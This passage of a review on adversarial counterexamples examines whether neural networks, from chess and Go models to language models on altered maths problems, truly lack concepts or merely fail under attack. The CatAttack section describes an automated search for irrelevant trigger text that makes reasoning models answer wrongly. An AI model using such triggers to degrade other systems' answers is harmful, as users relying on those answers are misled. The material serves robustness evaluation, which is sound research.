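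Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, challenged this conclusion by examining the activations of the same random-walk network. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also recover which intersection a move led to for 89% of legal moves. They then edited the activations to represent the taxi at another intersection next to the destination. The network's next move was the one that led to the destination from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit.

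Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal moves to the network losing track of its position. The activation patterns for different intersections overlap. When the drive has already been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the correct intersection can become weaker than the signal for another one. The network may then output a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the actual one.

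Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the success rate with 75% detours from 63% to 72%. Losing track therefore explains some of the failures, but more than a quarter of the routes still failed. Some of these may have failed for the simpler reason that a network trained on random walks tends to wander, and the test stops forcing detours only when the taxi has barely enough moves left to reach its destination.

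A missing map is still the better explanation for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues tested one such network and could reliably read the position for only 13% of intersections and recover where a move led only 24% of the time. The network succeeded on none of the routes with 75% detours. The results of Vafa and colleagues therefore still stand, but their explanation fits the shortest-path network better than the one trained on random walks. The detour test alone could not distinguish a missing map from a good map that the network uses unreliably.

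### Making chess networks play illegal moves

The detours were also a fairly weak form of search, because they used moves to which the network assigned low probability, and these don't necessarily lead to mistakes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) compared this approach with a more direct attack on chess networks. They trained 24 transformers to continue a game from its list of moves. On test games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity tested the claim that a network never replies to a legal sequence of moves with an illegal move.

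The strongest adversary looks one move ahead. Let $s$ be the moves so far, $W(s)$ the set of legal next moves, and $M(b \mid sa)$ the probability that the network gives to reply $b$ after move $a$. The adversary plays

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa),$$

which is the legal move that makes some illegal reply as likely as possible. This needs only the network's probabilities, and the rules of chess serve as an exact oracle.

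None of the 24 networks passed. The adversary made one network, trained on 10 million random games, play an illegal move in 97% of games across 1,000 different openings. Random legal moves did so in 67% of games, and detours like those Vafa and colleagues used did so in 52%. Across all the networks, detours worked about as well as random moves. A system that handles forced detours may therefore still fail against a more direct search.

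Even without an attack, ordinary errors can add up over a long game. A network that moves legally 99.75% of the time would make at least one illegal move in about 16% of games with 70 replies. When White played the moves to which the network gave the highest probability, the network trained on random games failed 17% of the time. The 97% failure rate under attack is too high to be explained by the accumulation of ordinary errors.

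A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust when games started from openings in the training data, where the adversary succeeded in just under 40% of games. The success rate rose to 86% when each game began with 60 random legal moves instead. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that networks trained on good games tend to make moves that lead back to familiar positions, which hides how poorly they have learned the rules.

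Not all of these failures count against a claim limited to the game lengths seen in training. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many of the networks became extremely unreliable beyond that point, especially those trained to predict every legal move at once. The overall success rates can include these late failures, so a tester evaluating the narrower claim should count only illegal moves within the first 150.

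The study also tested whether the networks used the information about the board in their activations. A probe, which is a simple classifier, estimated from the activations which piece stood on each square. A second adversary chose moves that made this estimate as bad as possible, but it was often no better than random play at provoking illegal moves. In the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves this adversary provoked would have been legal on the probe's estimated board.

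These networks may therefore contain a fairly accurate picture of the board without using it to choose legal moves, which is one form of missing concept. But the probe read only the last layer. The taxi network's position signal had its clearest effect much earlier in the network, so the chess networks might also use board information in layers the study didn't probe.

### Editing problems without changing the answer

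Some algorithmic problems are hard for any program to solve, which can make a network's answers hard to check. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) avoid having to solve each altered problem from scratch. They start from a solved problem and make only edits whose effect on the answer they can prove.

One of their problems is satisfiability. A formula consists of clauses, and each clause lists some variables or their negations. The question is whether true or false values for the variables can make at least one entry in every clause true. The following edits never change the answer:

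- If the formula has a known solution, entries can be added or removed freely, provided that every clause keeps at least one entry that the solution makes true.
- If the formula has no solution, entries can be removed as long as no clause becomes empty, because this only makes the clauses harder to satisfy.
- If the formula has no solution, clauses can also be added, changed or removed, provided that some set of clauses that can't all be true remains.

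In the travelling-salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The team adds a new city $Z$ between two neighbours $P$ and $Q$ on the best route. If $\omega$ is the distance between two cities, the detour through $Z$ adds

$$\omega(P,Z) + \omega(Q,Z) - \omega(P,Q).$$

If inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ adds less length than inserting it between any other pair of cities, the new best route is the old one with $Z$ inserted there. This is because removing $Z$ from any route through all the cities leaves a route at least as long as the old best one, and putting $Z$ back adds at least as much length as inserting it between $P$ and $Q$.

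One test of these edits used NeuroSAT, a network that judges whether a formula has a solution. It judged 89% of ordinary formulas with 10 to 40 variables correctly. On formulas with a solution, changing 0.2% of the entries brought its accuracy below 50%, and changing 5% brought it below 20%. Random changes of the same size had little effect, so an average over random variations would have missed the problem.

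Training on edited formulas raised NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack from 50% to 54%, while training on 10% more ordinary formulas didn't help.

Adding five cities was also enough to cause errors in a network trained to predict whether a route of a given length existed. When one existed, the attack usually made the network predict that it didn't. The training problems had 20 to 40 cities, so a tester who wanted to stay within that range would have to start with at most 35.

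The networks date from 2019, so these accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. The edits are still valid for testing newer solvers because they depend only on the mathematics of the problems.

### How language models add and subtract

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and may do it quite differently from networks trained only to add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Llama 3 had to answer short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step. It represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive separate digits to add column by column.

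The team first located the parts of the model that mattered by patching in activations from a different problem. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on this kind of arithmetic. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to properties such as the range of one of the numbers. For 226 − 68, several neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. The team matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern, counting an overlap of more than 60% as a match.

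Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor simply memorise answers. Quirke and colleagues cite a later analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found a similar mixture, with lookup tables combined with an estimate of the answer's size. They do not claim that the method they found in small networks also appears in large language models.

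Partial rules can together give the right answer every time within a limited range. If one set of neurons narrows the answer to 150 through 159 and another narrows it to numbers ending in 8, only 158 is left. Evidence that a model uses partial rules therefore doesn't prove that a counterexample exists among numbers up to 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues also identified the important parts of the model using only problems it had answered correctly, so those parts explain its successes more directly than its errors.

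For addition, someone could settle the question by testing every case, since only 501,501 ordered pairs of whole numbers, including zero, have a sum of at most 1,000. Errors concentrated where few of the rules apply, or where the rules favour different answers, would support the heuristics account. If the errors occurred mainly in sums with long carries instead, the model would probably be doing something closer to column-by-column addition, even though its input has no columns.

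## Altered and adversarial reasoning problems for language models

To solve a word problem, a language model has to work out which calculations to do and then do them. GSM8K, a collection of about 8,800 school problems published in 2021, tests both skills, but it is so widely available that a model may have seen the problems and their answers in training. Researchers therefore alter familiar problems and check whether models can still solve them.

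The table shows four kinds of alteration, with the right answers in brackets. The examples come from the studies discussed below, except for the new numbers in the first row, which are invented but fall within the ranges one study used.

| What it tests | Original problem | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | A set of 62 toys has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. How many balls are there? (14) | The same question with 200 toys, 40 blocks, 30 stuffed animals and 25 rings (105) |
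| Relevance | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? (190) | The same, except that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average (190) |
| Choice of method | Three of the ten people at a round table, picked at random, give a talk. What is the chance that they sat in three consecutive seats? (1/12) | The three speak in a set order. What is the chance that the second speaker sat next to both the first and the third? (1/36) |
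| Sensitivity to unrelated text | The first two of 12 coin flips are heads. What is the chance of at least 10 heads in total? (7/128) | The same, followed by "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" (7/128) |

### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems. It tested 25 models on all of them. Each model saw eight worked examples first and reasoned step by step. A model that had memorised answers should do worse on the new versions. The table shows some of the scores, including those for a version with irrelevant clauses. All of these models are now more than two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

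| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names. Scores also varied from one test set to another. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

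Critics objected that much of this could be chance. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. Variation between test sets is also to be expected. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem independently, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of

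$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.79 \times 0.21} \approx 4.1$$

points. Gemma 2 9B's scores had a standard deviation of only 3.0.

The new numbers were also larger. The template for the toy problem draws the total from between 100 and 500, which excludes the original total of 62. The critics estimated that larger numbers would cut the chance that Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, gets all the arithmetic in this problem right from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's overall score fell by 5.9 points, so arithmetic errors could explain most of the drop if the other templates also make the numbers larger.

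Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others. Scores changed significantly for eight models, but for four of them the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers in the problems.

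They also changed the format of the worked examples to find the cause of the errors. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a Python program to do the calculation, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when it first listed the given quantities, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. But a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a drop, because a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points.

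Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumption that errors are chance events. They argue that someone who understands a problem should not start getting it wrong because a character has a new name. This is a good reply to the claim that a model can solve every version of a problem it has solved once. Most of the models always chose the most likely next token, so their answers changed because of the new wording, not random sampling. But the reply doesn't show that the models had memorised answers, because an unstable calculation would produce the same kind of failure.

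### Irrelevant sentences

Accuracy dropped far more when Mirzadeh's team added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Even the critics of the team's statistics found that all 25 models did significantly worse. On the kiwi problem, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause, often didn't help.

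Some of these answers are clearly wrong. One problem is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The current prices add up to $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Other cases are less clear. In one, a buyer gets ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, and the intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which fits a possible reading of the oddly worded question.

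*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, tested how much this ambiguity matters. Apple, where Mirzadeh and most of the team worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant and approved only 117. In one rejected clause, a review changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which could well affect the player's total.

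Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o were tested on these problems in March 2026. With all 945, scores fell by nearly the same amount as in the original study. With only the approved clauses, scores fell by no more than two points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero. This was true even of GPT-4o, so ambiguous wording may explain much of the 2024 result as well.

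However, the filter may have made the test too easy, because the clauses most likely to mislead a model are also the ones a checker is most likely to call ambiguous. When Opus did the checking, it approved 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. With only 117 problems, the margin of error for a model that gets 95% right is about four points either way, so the result rules out a 30-point drop on clear problems but not a small one. A better filter would keep the altered problems on which human solvers agree.

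### Small edits that require a different method

A model that ignores irrelevant details and handles new numbers may still apply a familiar method where it doesn't work. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from US high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students produced two edited versions of each problem, changing as little of the wording as possible. In the simple version, the answer changes but the original method still works, while in the hard version that method fails. A second person checked every answer, and the team rechecked all the problems where o1-mini's answer differed from the reference answer.

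| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The round-table problem shows how a hard edit works. In the original, 10 of the 120 ways to choose three people put them in consecutive seats, so the probability is 1/12. In the altered version, the middle person must also speak second of the three. This happens one time in three, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes mentioned the new condition but reduced it to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

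All 18 models did worse on the hard edits, but this alone doesn't show that they were repeating a familiar method. The hard edits need more advanced mathematics by design, so a model that reasoned well about easier problems would also lose points.

The wrong answers are more informative. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. On the round-table problem, Claude succeeded in half of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. Another problem asked o1-mini for the smallest whole number that satisfied an equation, but in 5 of 20 attempts it listed every solution, as the original problem had required. The models often solved the altered problems, so they could at least sometimes distinguish them from the originals.

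Showing models the original problem and its solution helped with many hard edits, presumably because the solution contained useful mathematics, but it also led them to get problems wrong that they had previously solved. For most models, the net gain was less than five points.

### Triggers that transfer from a weaker model

Instead of writing distractions by hand, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for them automatically with a method called CatAttack. Their target was DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Because R1 is slow and expensive to query, they searched on the related but weaker DeepSeek V3:

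1. GPT-4o adds some text before or after a mathematics problem, and checks that the meaning hasn't changed.
2. DeepSeek V3 answers the altered problem.
3. Another model compares this answer with the reference answer.
4. If V3 was right, GPT-4o revises the text and tries again, up to 20 times.
5. The researchers give the successful problems to R1.

The search covered 1,618 problems, left from an initial 2,000 after removing the 382 that V3 got wrong without any added text. It succeeded on 574 of them, or 35%. R1 also got 114 of those 574 wrong, a transfer rate of 20%.

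People checked the 114 problems that seemed to fool R1 and found that only 60% still had their original meaning. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 valid counterexamples.

Repeated attempts also inflate the 35% success rate. Suppose that V3 makes a random mistake on 2% of attempts, whatever text is added. The chance of at least one mistake in 20 attempts is then

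$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

Real mistakes are concentrated in harder problems, so chance would probably produce fewer successes than this. But measuring how much the added text contributed would require a control that gave V3 the unaltered problem up to 20 times.

The researchers then picked three triggers that could be added to any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They tested these triggers on 225 new problems. R1 failed on 4.5% of the problems with at least one of the triggers, compared with a base rate of 1.5%. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs failed on 8%, which was 2.83 times its own base rate.

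Rajeev and colleagues say the fact about cats more than doubles a model's chance of getting a problem wrong. But their table, if it lists the triggers in the same order as the text, shows no increase for R1 and a 24% increase for the smaller model. The suggested answer affected R1 the most, doubling its errors, but a hint from the person asking isn't really irrelevant.

The threefold increase is also uncertain because three triggers give a model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single run, three independent runs without any trigger would produce at least one error on about 4.4% of problems, almost the same as the reported 4.5%. The paper doesn't make clear whether the base rate allows for this. The numbers are also small, since 4.5% of 225 problems is only about ten.

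One of the paper's examples even seems to show a trigger correcting a mistake. Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight. If $B$ is Bob's weight and $J$ is Jim's, then

$$B - 3J = \tfrac{1}{4}B \;\Rightarrow\; J = \tfrac{1}{4}B \;\Rightarrow\; \tfrac{5}{4}B = 200 \;\Rightarrow\; B = 160.$$

In the paper, the model's answer changes from 171.43 to 160 after the trigger, a question about whether the answer might be around 175. Unless the paper misprints the problem or the answers, the model was wrong before the trigger and right after it. An automatic search relies on its reference answers, so if one is wrong, the search can count a correction like this as a success.

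### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Impossible problems and output limits can also produce invalid counterexamples. Both featured in a dispute that began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size. The researchers took 25 samples at each size and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero on all four puzzles, and the models began to write less reasoning as they approached that point. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

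One puzzle, River Crossing, involves pairs of actors and agents who share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. For four or more pairs, the boat held three people. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) points out that with a three-person boat the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, so only failures with five pairs or fewer count as counterexamples.

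The same team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only, ten times each. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The larger puzzle is much easier because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so nobody is separated from their agent. This takes 99 trips over and 98 back, all following the same rule. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

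The other disputed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. If a model needs about ten tokens to write each move, the solution takes about 2,500 tokens for eight disks and over 300,000 for fifteen, far more than the test's limit of 64,000. The limit can therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles, but it is less likely to explain failures at around eight disks.

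*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models did very well on the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks when asked for a program that prints the moves. The Decoder reports that the comment, partly the work of Claude 4 Opus, was never meant as a genuine rebuttal. Its point still matters, but textbooks commonly include a short program for this puzzle, so a model may only need to recall one. Writing the program doesn't show that the model can carry out hundreds of moves itself.

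To reduce the effect of the output limit, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini produce a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Its success rate still fell sharply at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

As in KataGo's long composed position, occasional errors could add up to a collapse. If a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time, its chance of a perfect $n$-disk solution is $0.99^{2^n-1}$, or 73% for five disks, 28% for seven and 8% for eight. Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help, which fits better with trouble carrying out the steps than with ignorance of the method.

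The dispute was partly about what the puzzles tested. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, argued that a language model with a code interpreter can certainly do this kind of general reasoning, and asked why anyone should judge the model without its tools. The Hanoi failures suggest that a model cannot carry out a long procedure unaided, but they don't show that a system with a code interpreter would fail to solve the puzzle.

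### Paired Go positions for a language model

A Go move gives atari if it leaves an enemy group with one liberty. A short program can check this exactly, and moving a single stone can change the right answer. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) used both properties in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* to build minimal pairs for a language model that recommends and explains Go moves.

Researchers created 1,000 pairs of Go positions from professional games. In the first position of each pair, move A gives atari. In the second, one stone is in a different place, which gives the enemy group an extra liberty, so A no longer gives atari. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of LoGos, further trained on Go terms, commentary and KataGo's estimates of winning chances.

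The model judged A correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of the pairs. It called A atari in both positions in 58.1% of pairs and in neither in 25.8%, so moving the decisive stone did not change its answer in about 84% of pairs. In the remaining 1.5%, it got both positions wrong.

Scoring single positions would have hidden much of this. The model was right about 72.7% of the first positions and 40.4% of the second, for an average of 57%. Always answering "atari" would score 50% on single positions and zero on pairs. The model responded to the stone in some cases, and when its answer changed, it changed in the right direction about nine times in ten. In 91.8% of pairs, it also correctly judged a second move, B, as not atari in both positions, so it wasn't calling every move atari.

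Accuracy on moves that did give atari fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58% for groups of five or more. The model may be judging from nearby stones without tracing the whole group and counting its liberties, but other features of large groups could also explain the drop.

The mistake may also affect the model's choice of moves. In the second positions, A is a bad move. KataGo estimates its average winning chance at 4.6%, compared with 48.6% for B. When the model wrongly called A atari and clearly preferred one of the two moves, it chose A 90.8% of the time. When it correctly said that A wasn't atari, it chose A half the time. But it expressed a clear preference in only about a tenth of cases, and the researchers did not test whether the label caused the preference.

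This is strong evidence that one small, specially trained model lacks a reliable concept of atari, but it provides little evidence about larger models. Chen and colleagues did not compare training methods, so the extra training may have contributed to the errors. They also created the second position by changing an earlier move in the game, which may have made the move history look unusual. A pair with an equally unusual history but no change in liberties would test for this.

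### Controls for altered problems

Because a language model's answers vary, both the original and the altered problem need repeated runs. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, and the alterations have no effect. If the model attempts each version once, it will solve about 48 problems only in their original form and about 48 only in their altered form. Reporting only the first group would make the alterations look harmful. Both versions should get the same number of attempts, especially when the search keeps trying until it finds an error.

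Matching the problems' difficulty is harder. Problems with more steps give a model more chances to make a mistake, and larger numbers make each step harder. A tester can compare the altered problems with new ones that need the same mathematics but don't resemble any well-known problem. If a model does worse only on the altered problems, the familiar wording is probably misleading it.

Human scores are another check on difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, while the models they tested did worse. This suggests that the 2025 problems were not harder and that the models may have seen the 2024 problems in training. The comparison isn't conclusive because different students take the competition each year. With altered problems, having the same people try both the original and altered versions would avoid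 this limitation and also reveal ambiguous wording.

Contamination, where test problems end up in the training data, sometimes shows up as a drop in score when those problems are edited. Huang and colleagues edited problems from both the training and test sets of MATH. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but 7.3% after a simple edit. On the test problems, its score rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. The stronger o1-mini showed no such drop on either set. Altered benchmarks can also leak into training data. The GSM-Symbolic problems have been public since 2024, so a model from 2026 may have trained on them, and new alterations are a better test.

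Comparisons with and without extended reasoning should use the same underlying model and the same number of tokens, since a model without it can make several short attempts with the tokens used for one long one. Shojaee's team did this with two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and with DeepSeek R1 and V3. They counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt within the token limit succeeded. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better. Extended reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on the hardest ones. If extra reasoning removes a failure, the model had the necessary ability but didn't use it in a quick answer.

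### Models that also solve research-level mathematics

Problems about kiwis and coin flips are still useful tests for the leading models of late 2026, even though these models can prove new theorems, because a proof and a robustness test support different claims. A system needs to succeed only once to prove a theorem, and it can discard any number of failed attempts if a checker catches the errors. But a claim that a model ignores irrelevant details has to hold for every problem, including those it gets only one chance to answer. A model could therefore prove a difficult theorem and still make an elementary mistake, and neither result would be evidence against the other.

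The evidence from 2026 is mixed and comes from very different models. Clearly irrelevant clauses did not measurably hurt Claude Opus 4.6's performance, but Hu, Zhang and colleagues' search often changed the commercial model Jev's answers from right to wrong, and LoGos failed on most pairs of Go positions. Jev only chooses among fixed answers, and LoGos is a small model with special training, so neither result shows that a model capable of research mathematics has the same weaknesses. However, the Opus test was much weaker than the Jev test because it used prepared clauses and did not search for new ones that would make the model fail.

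A more informative test would run an adaptive search on a theorem-proving model, with people checking every altered problem before it counts. When the model fails a problem, the tester could ask it separately whether the added detail affects the answer. If the model correctly classifies the detail as irrelevant but still uses it in the calculation, it can distinguish relevant from irrelevant details but doesn't do so when solving the problem. If it gets both questions wrong, it may be unable to make that distinction, at least for that kind of problem.

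## What a counterexample does and does not show about how a model computes

A counterexample shows that a model got one legal input wrong. Concluding that the model lacks a concept takes a longer argument:

1. The model fails on a legal input $x$.
2. It also fails on other inputs that share some feature with $x$, so the failures form a class.
3. One concept would settle every case in that class.
4. The model therefore does not compute that concept, or does not use it on these inputs.

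Step 1 needs a valid input, a reliable oracle and repeated runs. Step 2 needs new members of the class, since the search chose the original ones for making the model fail. Suppose a model with the concept fails on 1% of the class and a model without it fails on 90%. A search that tries 10,000 inputs will almost certainly find failures in both, so finding one is only weak evidence of which model was tested. On 20 new inputs, though, the model with the concept would rarely fail more than once, and the model without it would fail about 18 times.

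For step 3, someone has to state the concept and show that it is sufficient, for example by writing a short program that uses it to answer every question in the class. The concept should also cover more than the known failures. If a tester defined it as "judging these particular rings correctly", every error would count as a missing concept and the claim would explain nothing. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related disagreement about how closely a machine must match human behaviour to have a given ability.

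Step 4 is an inference to the best explanation, so it can fail even when the other steps hold. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's failures can be evidence that it lacks an ability, but only if there is no equally good explanation on which it has the ability but still fails. For instance, language models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", usually because they received the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters.

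### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge a system has, from performance, what it does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know the right form. But someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they lack the knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines.

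A fair test removes obstacles that might hide an ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists measured where babies looked instead, the babies stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Fair tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case only its vocal tract stopped it from speaking, and it still didn't learn the grammar.

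Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. Some machine errors seem less strange after such adjustments. For example, changes that fool an image classifier are often too small for people to see. But when researchers designed changes that fooled classifiers even after the images passed through a model of the human retina, the altered images also fooled people who saw them briefly.

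Other differences between people and networks remain. Nine convolutional networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples.

KataGo also makes its errors on rings under fairly favorable conditions. It trained under the rules of the game, receives the whole board as input and can choose any legal move. It examines far more positions than the amateurs who would avoid the same mistakes.

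### Rival explanations and how to test them

Each of the following explanations could produce a class of failures in a model that has the relevant concept.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over a missing concept |
|---|---|
| Noise | The errors come and go on reruns, and new members of the class fail no more often than similar inputs outside it |
| Too little depth or time | The error disappears with as much search or reasoning as ordinary problems of the same depth need |
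| A general algorithm with one faulty part | The wrong answers would be right for a slightly different input, or correcting one part fixes every kind of case |
| A concept that a competing process outvotes | The activations contain the right answer, and disabling the competing process brings it out |
| A concept that the model rarely triggers | A hint that names the concept without giving the answer fixes new cases, while an irrelevant hint of the same length doesn't |

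Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give an example of a model getting an answer wrong because it had too little time. The experimental language model refines its answer through repeated internal steps. It was told that someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needed larger jars, and was asked what was too big. After a few steps it preferred "jars", but with more steps it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

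A network with a faulty part might carry correctly but read a 7 in the hundreds column as a 1. It would then answer 505 instead of 1105 for 720 + 385, because it would correctly add 120 and 385. A network that couldn't pass on a carry would instead fail wherever a carry had to pass through many columns.

Outvoting happens in small transformers that learn modular addition, where the count starts again after the highest number. Millière and Rathkopf cite work showing that such a network can contain a general method while memorised answers still spoil its results on new sums. The results improve once further training removes the memorised answers. Finding the right answer in a network's activations doesn't establish outvoting, though, because the network may make little use of that information.

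A language model's probabilities can reveal knowledge that its answers to direct questions don't. A tester can ask the model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating these probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

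Examples in a prompt can bring out an ability that a model doesn't show when given only the question. One study found that people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When a later study put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Noise is the least plausible explanation for KataGo's errors on rings, because several programs misjudge the same shapes. Limited search explains only part of the problem, since KataGo sometimes needed tens of thousands of visits to solve a trap three moves deep. A single faulty part would be a surprising cause, because several repairs each left other rings unsolved. Nobody has ruled out that KataGo judges the rings correctly but some other process overrides that judgment. Testing this would require experiments on the activations.

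### Human blind spots and correction

People also make systematic errors, and we don't conclude from them that people can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer two, although Noah built the Ark, not Moses.

Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models have given it even in versions where the mother had died.

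*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against comparing machines with an inflated picture of human ability, a bias it calls anthropofabulation.

People correct some such errors once someone points them out, whereas KataGo keeps losing in the same way. The Moses question is one example and, according to Wu, loops in Go are another. But other human errors persist in part. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has measured them, although that person stops relying on how they look.

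The comparison is also unfair because a network with fixed weights can't retain anything from one game to the next, and no one can explain a mistake to KataGo in words. Retraining is the closest equivalent to learning from a mistake, and KataGo does compare badly with people here, because it needed many practice games and then lost to another kind of ring. People can explain a mistake to a language model in the prompt, with mixed results. A few examples were enough for models to handle the nested sentences, but they often still used an irrelevant clause after seeing eight solved versions of the problem.

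Even when correcting a model works, its success doesn't show that it already had the concept. A beginner who misjudges loops until someone explains them may have lacked the concept until then. Success after a hint is evidence that the model already had the concept only if the hint contains too little information to teach it.

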